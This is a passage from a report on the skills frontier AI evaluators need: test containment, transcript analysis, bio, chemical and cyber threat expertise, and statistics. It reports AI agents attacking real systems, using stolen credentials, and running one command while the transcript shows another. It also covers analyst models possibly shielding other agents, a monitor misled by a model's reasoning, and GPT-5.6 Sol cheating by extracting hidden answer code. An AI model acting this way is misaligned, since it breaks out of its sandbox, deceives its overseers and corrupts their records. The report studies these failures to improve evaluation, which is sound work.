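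Some of these controls may lower a model's score. AISI allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, and a model without it may do worse. Anthropic allows tests that need the internet if both Anthropic and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its instructions. Someone therefore has to judge how much realism each question needs, which requires knowledge of both the threat and the engineering.

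### Analysing transcripts at scale

Nobody could have read all the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident in the time available. Two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. They had more than 70,000 messages and files to examine, along with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. OpenAI gave them free model time for the analysis, and they used about $400,000 worth, or roughly $300 per transcript.

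METR first had to make sure it had the right data. OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted that these were incomplete, OpenAI shared 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action behind each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

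Anthropic's first review, for example, missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and with them a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found the incident in August, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

The records may be false. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident found a way to run one command while the transcript showed another, and METR found signs of this in about 7% of its transcripts. The cases it found were small, obvious trials of the technique, but its automated search missed at least one known case, and METR could not rule out subtler ones.

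METR delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack. These analyst agents made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive.

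METR also considered whether the AI analysts might be lying. GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity that it knew was out of bounds, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more likely to protect them. METR did not notice any lies but was not confident that it would have. Its staff checked samples by hand but had to rely on much of the analysts' work, which ran to well over a thousand pages. METR still thinks the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

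Anthropic had a similar problem with a new monitor of its own, which reads a model's reasoning after a run. In testing, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

Human readers can make the same mistake. In July, Anthropic concluded that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, as the models had repeatedly written. Its staff later changed the evidence available to Mythos 5 and re-ran it from points in the transcript. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did until that evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what it had written. As well as reading transcripts carefully, evaluators therefore need to know when reading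 is not enough and how to design an experiment that would settle the question.

### What a work sample can show

An examiner could test several of these skills with realistic exercises. A candidate could look for faults in tasks that a panel of engineers has already audited, though panels sometimes disagree and the answers to a public audit are easy to find. Other exercises could use a sandbox with an open connection that the candidate has to find, or a transcript in which a model cheats, accompanied by an AI-written summary that leaves the cheating out. A candidate could also write a grader, which the examiner would run on correct, incomplete and dishonest solutions.

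In all of these exercises, the candidate knows there is probably something to find. Anthropic and Irregular each thought the environment was sealed, and testing one person at a keyboard would not have shown whether the two companies had understood each other. AISI's staff knew about the internet connection but mistakenly left an old decision in place while the models improved. They shut down the runs within an hour of discovering the problem, but the activity had begun three days earlier. Testing how someone responds to an alarm during an afternoon exercise cannot show whether they would have set up the right alarm months before.

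An organisation's record might provide better evidence of these habits, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic found its incidents only because it looked for them, and the first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. An evaluator with no reported incidents may be good at containment, or may not have checked for any.

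## Expertise in biological, chemical and cyber threats

A test can run without faults and still measure skills that have little to do with the danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives two examples. Questions about pathogens may test general microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon, and a capture-the-flag exercise may test puzzle-solving instead of the ability to carry out real attacks. To tell the difference, evaluators need a domain expert who knows how people make such weapons or break into networks.

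### What the expert adds at each step

An attack has many steps, and a model helps the attacker most at the step that would otherwise stop them. Domain experts try to identify that step from past cases and from what they expect models can do. If they choose wrongly, the evaluator may thoroughly test the model on a step attackers could complete without it. The Frontier Model Forum describes an alternative called threat simulation, in which people attempt a long stretch of the attack in a harmless form, some with the model and some without. This method doesn't require knowing beforehand which step would stop the attacker, though experts still have to choose realistic substitutes for the dangerous parts.

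Experts also write questions that a search engine can't answer. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), biologists with PhDs and at least a year of laboratory work wrote out procedures that they had used themselves and that did not appear online. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. They submitted more than 100 procedures, and 52 remained after they had checked one another's work, each with three questions about what might go wrong. The evaluators also blocked models from certain websites that publish procedures.

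Cyber evaluators have the same problem, because players publish solutions to public hacking contests. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute commissioned its own challenges early on. It also knew better than the contest organisers which threats it wanted to model.

Someone then has to judge whether an answer would work. In one test in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model gets a published laboratory procedure with a serious error added, along with a description of the failed result. It has to write its own fix instead of picking one from a list, which is more realistic but harder to mark. Ghanem says that in early 2025, the quickest way to assess malware written by a model was still to have a person grade it, partly because the model could use so many different techniques.

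Experts at AISI also probe new models by hand. They may pose as an unsophisticated attacker, ask how to achieve a harmful effect, and press for detail wherever an answer looks worrying. Ghanem says this can only give a qualitative result, but it may reveal an ability that no existing test covers.

Finally, the expert explains what a score means for real risk. AISI gave its chemistry and biology questions to people with PhDs or equivalent professional experience, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models have far surpassed the biology score. But AISI warns that knowledge alone is far from enough for a model to match a PhD researcher's laboratory support, so it also tests whether models can write procedures and troubleshoot experiments. A model that outscores chemists on written questions adds to the risk of a chemical weapon only if a lack of that knowledge would otherwise have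 stopped someone from making one.

### Models against virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published by Götting and colleagues in 2025, covers practical problems in virology experiments. Experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even within their own specialisms.

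The experts correctly answered only 21.1% of the questions that do not need an image, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report describes the VCT as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

### A trial in a physical laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help people do hands-on laboratory work. The study ran from June to August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models. The team then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,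 with the models' safety classifiers off.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were non-pathogenic. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately and working out the amount of RNA in a sample. The team gave participants goals but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

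The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Some other results favoured the models. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. The team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps in total, and the model group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them.

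Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis with the same result.

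The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference between the groups at the success rates it observed. The team had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable most novices to finish the work in eight weeks, but weak evidence that the models made no difference to the few who could.

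The tasks were also easier than a real project in some ways. The team supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA work, and did not require participants to join the steps into one continuous process. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case, because newer biology tools make fewer errors and novices' ability to get help from models will probably change. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the study and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

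### Why a high written score and a null result can both be right

The VCT compares a model with an expert, while the trial compares novices who have a model with novices who do not. A model can outscore experts on the VCT and still make little difference to novices in the trial, because its knowledge only helps if the novice asks for it, recognises a good answer and can put it into practice.

Participants had trouble with all of this. The VCT's questions come from experts, while novices may not know the technical terms or what to ask. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials. People with models made their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that sterile technique and the appearance of healthy cells may be easier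 to demonstrate than to describe. Tacit knowledge is the term for such know-how, which people use but cannot fully write down.

Poor elicitation may also have contributed. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so encouraging more use might not have helped.

Novices do much better with models when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes an experiment in which novices worked on biology problems for up to 13 hours. Those with models did substantially better than those without, and could match or exceed experts. Novices can evidently get expert knowledge out of a model in some conditions. This suggests that physical work was a large part of the obstacle in the laboratory trial, although the two experiments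 also used different tasks.

Automation may reduce that obstacle. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that a model wrote and ran a procedure that a laboratory robot used to successfully assemble DNA. A threat model that assumes a clumsy novice would not cover someone with access to such a robot, or a trained biologist, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. The VCT result may be a better guide than the trial to how much a model would help the biologist.

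### Designing a simulated cyberattack

The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack, is the cyber equivalent of the laboratory trial because the model has to carry out the attack as well as know how it works. The simulated corporate network has about 20 machines in four sections, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with its American counterpart. The designers built in a route to full control, which a real network may not have.

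Ghanem explains why AISI wanted more realistic tests than capture-the-flag challenges. Most of those challenges run on Linux servers, and every machine can usually connect to every other, whereas companies also use Windows and divide their networks with firewalls. An attacker on a company network has to explore, follow false leads and backtrack. Contest designers leave out much of this because players would find it boring, but Ghanem thinks it is probably among the most important things to measure.

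The designer therefore needs to know how attackers work and how companies build their networks. The details have to fit together, so that a document on one machine might reveal how another part of the network is set up. Ghanem says this is hard to achieve with tools that generate ranges automatically. AISI chose to run virtual machines on its own physical servers, which let it use several operating systems and control the network closely. Building a range this way requires infrastructure engineers as well as attackers.

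AISI credits the security company SpecterOps with designing and building cyber ranges for its research. SpecterOps' sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, claims that the designers carry out the same kinds of attack in clients' real networks. Ghanem thinks suitable ranges are rare partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real systems. Many existing ranges teach people about one weakness at a time, and others suit older kinds of AI.

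A test may omit even an expert's main concern. Ghanem said the first thing he would probably check was whether a model could avoid detection. The Last Ones cannot test this because it has no defenders. The AI Security Institute plans to add defenders and monitoring to later ranges.

The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, but its evaluation of Mythos Preview does not explain where the figure comes from. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, for its shorter cyber tasks, AISI timed experts on more than a third and relied on expert estimates for the rest. AISI has only a few timed attempts at the six longest of these tasks, which take eight hours or more, and acknowledges that other experts could be faster or slower. Lyptus Research's study of cyber task lengths involved only ten professional security experts, according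 to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The 20 hours is best treated as a rough estimate that the attack would take an expert a few working days.

### How far experts disagree

Experts write the answer keys, set the human scores that models have to beat, and predict how dangerous a model would be. Their scores on biology and chemistry tests vary widely:

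| Test | Human score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| VCT questions without images | 21.1% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Questions about images of laboratory work | 22% on average | *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* |
| AISI's biology questions | 38% | AISI |
| 350 virology questions from SecureBio | 40% on average | *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* |
| 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures | 42% median, 54% consensus | *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* |
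| AISI's chemistry questions | 48% | AISI |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 80% consensus | *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* |

A model that scored 35% would beat the human average on the image questions but fall below it on SecureBio's questions. Tests also define experts differently. The test of faulty procedures used 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience, while AISI also accepted people with, for example, at least four years in biosecurity policy. Calling a model "better than experts" therefore means little unless the evaluator names the test and describes the experts.

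The consensus scores give some idea of how much experts disagree. The consensus of the 19 scientists scored 12 points higher than the median scientist. The two scores would have been the same if all the scientists had given the same answers, so they must have made different mistakes. On the multiple-choice test, the most common expert answer matched the answer key on 80% of questions. On the rest, either that answer or the key was wrong, and it would take further expert review to find out which. The errors in FrontierMath show that answer keys are not always right.

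These figures are only indirect evidence about grading, because they do not measure how often two experts would give the same written answer different marks. An evaluator could measure that by having two people grade a sample of answers independently.

Experts also misjudged the laboratory trial. In a related study, subject specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. They expected models to more than double the success rate, but Hong and colleagues observed rates of 6.6% in the internet group and 5.2% in the model group. The predictions are averages, so they don't show how much individual forecasters disagreed.

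The trial also cast doubt on the common view that growing cells would be the step that stops a novice. People traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. An evaluator who had tested models only on cell growing would have missed the steps more likely to stop a novice.

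Experts can agree on the data and still disagree about the risk. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help to a novice is meaningful. A 1.4-fold increase in success might reassure someone who expected a much larger effect and alarm someone who thinks any increase is too much.

Expert judgements about novices' abilities can also go out of date quickly. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes research in which people had eight hours to solve hacking challenges using chatbots from August 2025. The harder challenges were very difficult for novices and even for technical users, some of whom had a cybersecurity background. RAND now says that people without any cyber expertise can solve all of these challenges with AI agents.

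### Credentials and mixed teams

Domain expertise has the most established credentials of the skills that evaluation requires. A biologist or chemist can show a doctorate and a record of laboratory work, and a security specialist can hold a practical hacking certificate. These credentials help in choosing who should write and check questions. Someone who had never worked in a laboratory could not have supplied 52 usable procedures from their own experience.

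None of these credentials shows that the holder can test a model. A virologist can earn a doctorate without learning to tell a model's refusal from its lack of knowledge, or to notice that a harness has deleted the model's reasoning. A skilled hacker may build a realistic test network and fail to notice that it has an open connection to the internet. A machine-learning engineer who lacks domain expertise, meanwhile, may get the best possible score from a model on questions that have nothing to do with what stops an attacker.

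The Frontier Model Forum says that people who review evaluation methods need deep expertise in both the risk and the science of evaluation. Some individuals may have both, but a team can also combine them. Hong and colleagues had advisers on virology, biosecurity and national security, and an independent statistician assigned participants to the groups. Staff from AI companies, RAND and SecureBio also helped design the study. The tasks in *ABC-Bench* combine biology with software, such as programming a laboratory robot. A biologist alone might miss a fault in the code, and a programmer might not realise that a procedure would fail in the laboratory.

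*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) describes a way for governments to assemble such teams. A public institute can contract outside specialists to develop tests with its own staff. The institute gains rare expertise and can still use classified information. Much of the work on biological tests requires no security clearance, so academic virologists can often take part.

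The main objection to mixed teams is that knowledge can get lost between their members. Thurnherr and colleagues list coordination costs as a disadvantage of joint development, and the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular over internet access shows how serious the consequences can be. Each specialist therefore needs to know enough about the others' work to question it. For example, a virologist who sees a poor answer should ask whether the model ran out of tokens, and an engineer who sees a high score should ask whether the answers would work in a laboratory.

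This affects what a certificate could cover, because a team's competence may depend on one virologist or cyber range designer. That competence changes when the person leaves, even if everyone who remains still holds a valid certificate.

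## Statistics and the design of experiments

Statistics looks like the easiest of an evaluator's skills to examine, because the formulas are well established and most calculations have one right answer. *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by Miller (2024) of Anthropic, showed how to apply methods from other sciences to language models, and later advice to evaluators draws on it. Miller observed that developers tend to print the highest score in bold without checking whether chance could explain the lead.

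### The error in a score

Suppose a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly. A different set of similar questions would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error estimates how large that difference typically is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If evaluators repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true rate. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, so its interval runs from about 50% to 70%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions.

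The formula assumes that each answer is either right or wrong and that the questions are independent and numerous. Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models was unusual in 2024 for giving confidence intervals. But Miller points out that the report used this formula even for tests that award partial credit, which tends to make the intervals too wide. The report also treated related questions as independent, which probably made some intervals too narrow.

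Related questions form a cluster. Several questions about one passage of text are an example, because a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller recommends a clustered standard error:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the simple standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every pair of different questions i and j in the same cluster, counted in both orders. If a model tends to get the questions in a cluster right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the clustered error is larger than the simple one. Miller found that the clustered error was three times the simple one on DROP, a reading test. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in many languages, it was almost twice the simple one.

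Tests of dangerous abilities often contain clusters of related questions. The biologists who wrote up 52 unpublished laboratory procedures attached three questions to each. If a model always got all three right or all three wrong, the 156 answers would carry no more information than 52 independent ones, and the true standard error would be 1.7 times the one calculated by treating all 156 as independent. Repeated attempts at a task also form a cluster. Ten attempts at each of 12 mathematics problems produce 120 results but cover only 12 problems.

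Repeating questions does help up to a point. If a model attempts each question K times, then

variance of the average score = (V + W/K)/n

where the variance is the square of the standard error, V is the variation in difficulty between questions, and W is the average variation between attempts at the same question. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, a second attempt at every question cuts the variance by a third. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds, and after that only more questions will help.

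Miller advises against trying to remove the variation by lowering the model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its output is), as a beginner might. Lowering it changes the behaviour under test and can even increase the variance between questions. It also doesn't remove all the randomness. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs vary even at a temperature of zero, partly because of how providers batch requests.

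### Comparing two models

If two models answer separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). If both answer the same questions, the evaluator can compare them question by question, which usually gives a smaller error:

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores across the questions. It is usually positive because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. The extra precision requires no further testing, but it does require each model's result on every question, so an outsider who has only the published averages cannot calculate r.

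Miller illustrates the method with invented results for two models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads by about 3 points on two tests, and Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a third, so Dreadnought looks better. Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant in a paired analysis that accounts for clusters. The test Galleon won has 5,000 questions, while one of the tests Dreadnought won has 164.

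An evaluator can work out in advance whether a test is large enough. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, the number of questions needed is about

n = 7.85 × v/δ²

where v is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a question. Miller sets v at 1/9 and δ at 3 percentage points, gets 969 questions, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. There is a slip in this example. The conditions he describes, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5, give a v of 1/12, which reduces the requirement to about 730.

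Many tests of dangerous abilities contain far fewer than 730 questions. Under similar assumptions, a test with 198 questions can reliably detect only a difference of about 13 points or more if each model answers each question once, or about 7 points or more if it answers each question ten times. An evaluator with such a test may be unable to tell whether a new model is slightly more dangerous than the last one. Power calculations also require guessing the results in advance. The laboratory trial of novices was too small because its designers had expected far more people to succeed.

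### Very few runs

Long simulated attacks are expensive, so evaluators may have only ten results. The simple formula for the standard error works badly with so few. It fails completely when a model never succeeds, because it gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator were certain that the model could never do the task.

When a model fails all n test runs, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on its success rate, p, at roughly 3/n. The limit comes from setting the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5% and solving for p. For ten failures in ten runs, the rule gives 30% and the exact calculation gives 26%, so the model might still succeed in a quarter of future runs. To show that its success rate is below 1%, the evaluator would need about 300 runs with no successes.

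In the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, one version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a later version finished it in 6 of 10. Reported as a doubled success rate, this would sound like a large advance.

An exact interval uses the probability of each possible number of successes instead of the standard error. For 3 successes in 10, the lower limit is the success rate at which 3 or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the rate at which 3 or fewer would. The method gives intervals of about 7% to 65% for the earlier version and about 26% to 88% for the later one. These are wider than the Wilson intervals because the exact method is more conservative.

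Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant, so the overlap here does not show whether the versions differ. Fisher's exact test compares them directly. If the version made no difference, every way of distributing the 9 successes among the 20 runs would be equally likely. Of the 167,960 ways, 62,120 produce a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6. The p-value is therefore about 0.37, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The later version would have needed 9 successes in its own runs for the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

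So the data show neither that the later version is better nor that the two are equally good. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, an experiment with ten runs of each version would reach significance only about 12% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take roughly 50 runs of each.

The data show that both versions can finish the attack. For someone defending a network like this one, the comparison may matter less than the lower limit on the later version's success rate, because even at 26%, an attacker who can try several times will probably get in.

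These intervals also apply to only one simulated network. They account for variation between runs, but more runs on that network would not show how much success varies from one network to another. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction for question-and-answer tests. It calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variance.

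### How long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can do

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a success, and that decision can matter more than the sampling error. METR measures a model's software ability by its 50% time horizon, which is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

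METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None reported |

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes tasks within the rules. It may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the attempts avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the upper limit rises to more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to get a pass by any means, which may matter to someone worried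 about models tampering with their graders but is a poor measure of software engineering.

There is no formula for choosing between these treatments. The confidence intervals don't help, because each one accounts for chance under only one of METR's ways of scoring cheating. The interval around the 11.3-hour estimate ends at 40 hours, well below both of the other estimates.

The estimates would have been somewhat uncertain even without the cheating. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so estimates in that range depend on very little data. METR considered none of its three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores. The conclusion is reasonable, but those scores came from OpenAI, whose model METR was evaluating.

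METR thinks that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat, so a further experiment with clearer rules might produce more honest attempts. Someone would still have to decide which shortcuts are legitimate.

### Whether a test measures what it claims to

METR's difficulty is one of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well published benchmarks handle construct validity. Twenty-nine expert reviewers examined the 445 benchmarks that met the study's criteria, drawn from the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences up to 2024.

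| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in nearly every paper they reviewed. Even among the benchmarks with a definition of what they measured, 47.8% measured something whose definition is contested, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of all the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

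One of their examples is a mathematics exam that does not allow calculators. Exam writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Adding more questions from the same exam would reduce the standard error but would not fix this problem.

The review covers academic papers, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss influential benchmarks from companies and specialist fields. It is therefore weak evidence about the evaluations that METR and the AI Security Institute run today, but better evidence about habits in the research field that many evaluators come from. Only about one in six of the papers reviewed took the statistical step that is easiest to teach.

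Statistics can partly check construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two long-standing criteria from psychology. Scores on tests meant to measure the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and the correlations should also separate that ability from others (discriminant validity). If a test of hacking skill ranked models exactly as a general knowledge quiz did, that would be a reason to doubt that it measured hacking.

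But tests can agree with one another because they share a flaw. Several written virology tests might rank models in the same order yet all miss the hands-on difficulties that stopped novices in the laboratory. Detecting this would require comparing the results with performance outside the written tests, which is slow and expensive.

### What recent guidance asks for

The AI Security Institute announced the International Network's first best-practice document in July 2026. The document recommends that evaluators state what their definition of an ability leaves out, use power analysis where possible to choose the number of questions, run each question several times, and report standard errors or intervals with the results.

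The Network also asks evaluators to choose a summary statistic that suits their purpose. An average is suitable for describing typical performance, while the worst case may be more useful for assessing risk. Counting a question as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds measures something different from the average success rate, so evaluators should say which they used. The document describes preregistration, which means agreeing on objectives and methods before collecting data, as best practice. This would stop evaluators from choosing among several analyses after seeing the results.

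The guidance is least helpful for the hardest judgements. It does not cover agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps, such as the simulated network attack and METR's software tasks. The Network also does not say what an evaluator with little money should do first.

NIST gives similar advice in a draft guide to automated benchmarks, which it announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guide covers setting objectives, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It is mainly for technical staff, including those at third-party evaluators.

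NIST's statistical report followed in February and is more demanding. It recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. With data from 22 language models on three benchmarks, this approach often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, though it relies on more assumptions. It also helped find suspicious questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The writers may have misjudged the difficulty, or different questions may be hard for people and for models.

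On 24 November 2026, NIST issued a draft on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. It is uncertain how quickly NIST will develop this work. Earlier in November, the Associated Press (2026) reported that NIST's AI centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research.

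### What an examination can test

An examination can easily test calculations, such as the confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 or the number of questions needed to detect a 5-point difference. Software can do these too, so a candidate's choice of method is better evidence of skill. An examiner could hand over the 156 answers about laboratory procedures without mentioning that they come in groups of three, and see whether the candidate notices. The examiner could also present the results of ten failed runs and ask whether the model is safe.

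Such questions have right answers only if the examiner states the purpose of the evaluation. NIST says there is no "one-size-fits-all formula" for measuring AI performance, and that the evaluator has to choose a method that suits the goal. A candidate who knows that the goal is to predict performance on new questions can pick the right standard error, but on the job the evaluator often has to work out the goal as well.

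Skill at deciding what to measure is much harder to mark. Examiners could give candidates the GPT-5.6 Sol results and ask what each of the three figures measures. They would probably agree to fail a candidate who reported 270 hours without mentioning the cheating, but they might disagree about which figure a good evaluator would put first, or whether to publish one at all.

The review by Bean and colleagues gives some idea of how far markers might disagree. Two reviewers independently assessed each of 46 papers using the same list of questions. Their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers were specialists answering multiple-choice questions about finished papers, and examiners marking open-ended answers could easily agree less.

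The question would also give away part of the answer, as with the engineering exercises. METR's staff first had to discover that the model was cheating, then recognise that their usual scoring rule was no longer reliable. A preregistered plan from an earlier evaluation might be better evidence of this skill, because it records what the evaluator decided to measure, and why, before the results could influence the choice.

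## How evaluators learn the work and how employers test them

Frontier model evaluation has no established professional qualification. People learn it on the job or from free online materials, and employers devise their own tests of competence. If the work depends on know-how that nobody can write down, no manual or written examination will capture it.

### Know-how that people cannot write down

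The philosopher Michael Polanyi explained tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick a familiar face out of a crowd, for example, but usually can't say how.

The sociologist Harry Collins found a similar case in physics. His paper *The TEA Set* (1974) describes how British laboratories tried to copy a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Nobody managed it from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had personal contact with someone who had built a working laser. Advice from a go-between who had never built one was not enough, and even good contacts did not guarantee success.

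Collins later explained part of the difficulty. One electrical lead had to be short, but the early builders did not know its length mattered, so they did not mention it. People who copied the layout of a working laser got it right without knowing why. Once physicists understood the effect, they could explain it in a sentence.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins calls knowledge of this sort relational. People could write it down, but they keep it secret, don't realise it matters, or don't realise that others lack it. He distinguishes it from somatic knowledge, which is in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle, and from collective knowledge, which people absorb from a community, such as how to cycle in a particular country's traffic.

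Much of the knowledge used in elicitation seems to be relational, meaning that it could be written down even if nobody has done so yet. The fault that OpenAI found in the ARC-AGI-3 harness resembles the laser's lead in this way. Staff had to discover for themselves that reasoning was being deleted, but now anyone can add that to a checklist. METR's guidelines on spurious failures and Anthropic's rules for containing cyber tests also turn experience into instructions. Some of the know-how is now built into software such as Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation tool, which gives beginners sandboxes, transcripts and graders that earlier evaluators had to build.

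In the hacking contest, 17 hours of work on a harness matched 500 hours. This doesn't establish that people can learn the skill quickly, because the competitor who spent 17 hours may have had years of related experience.

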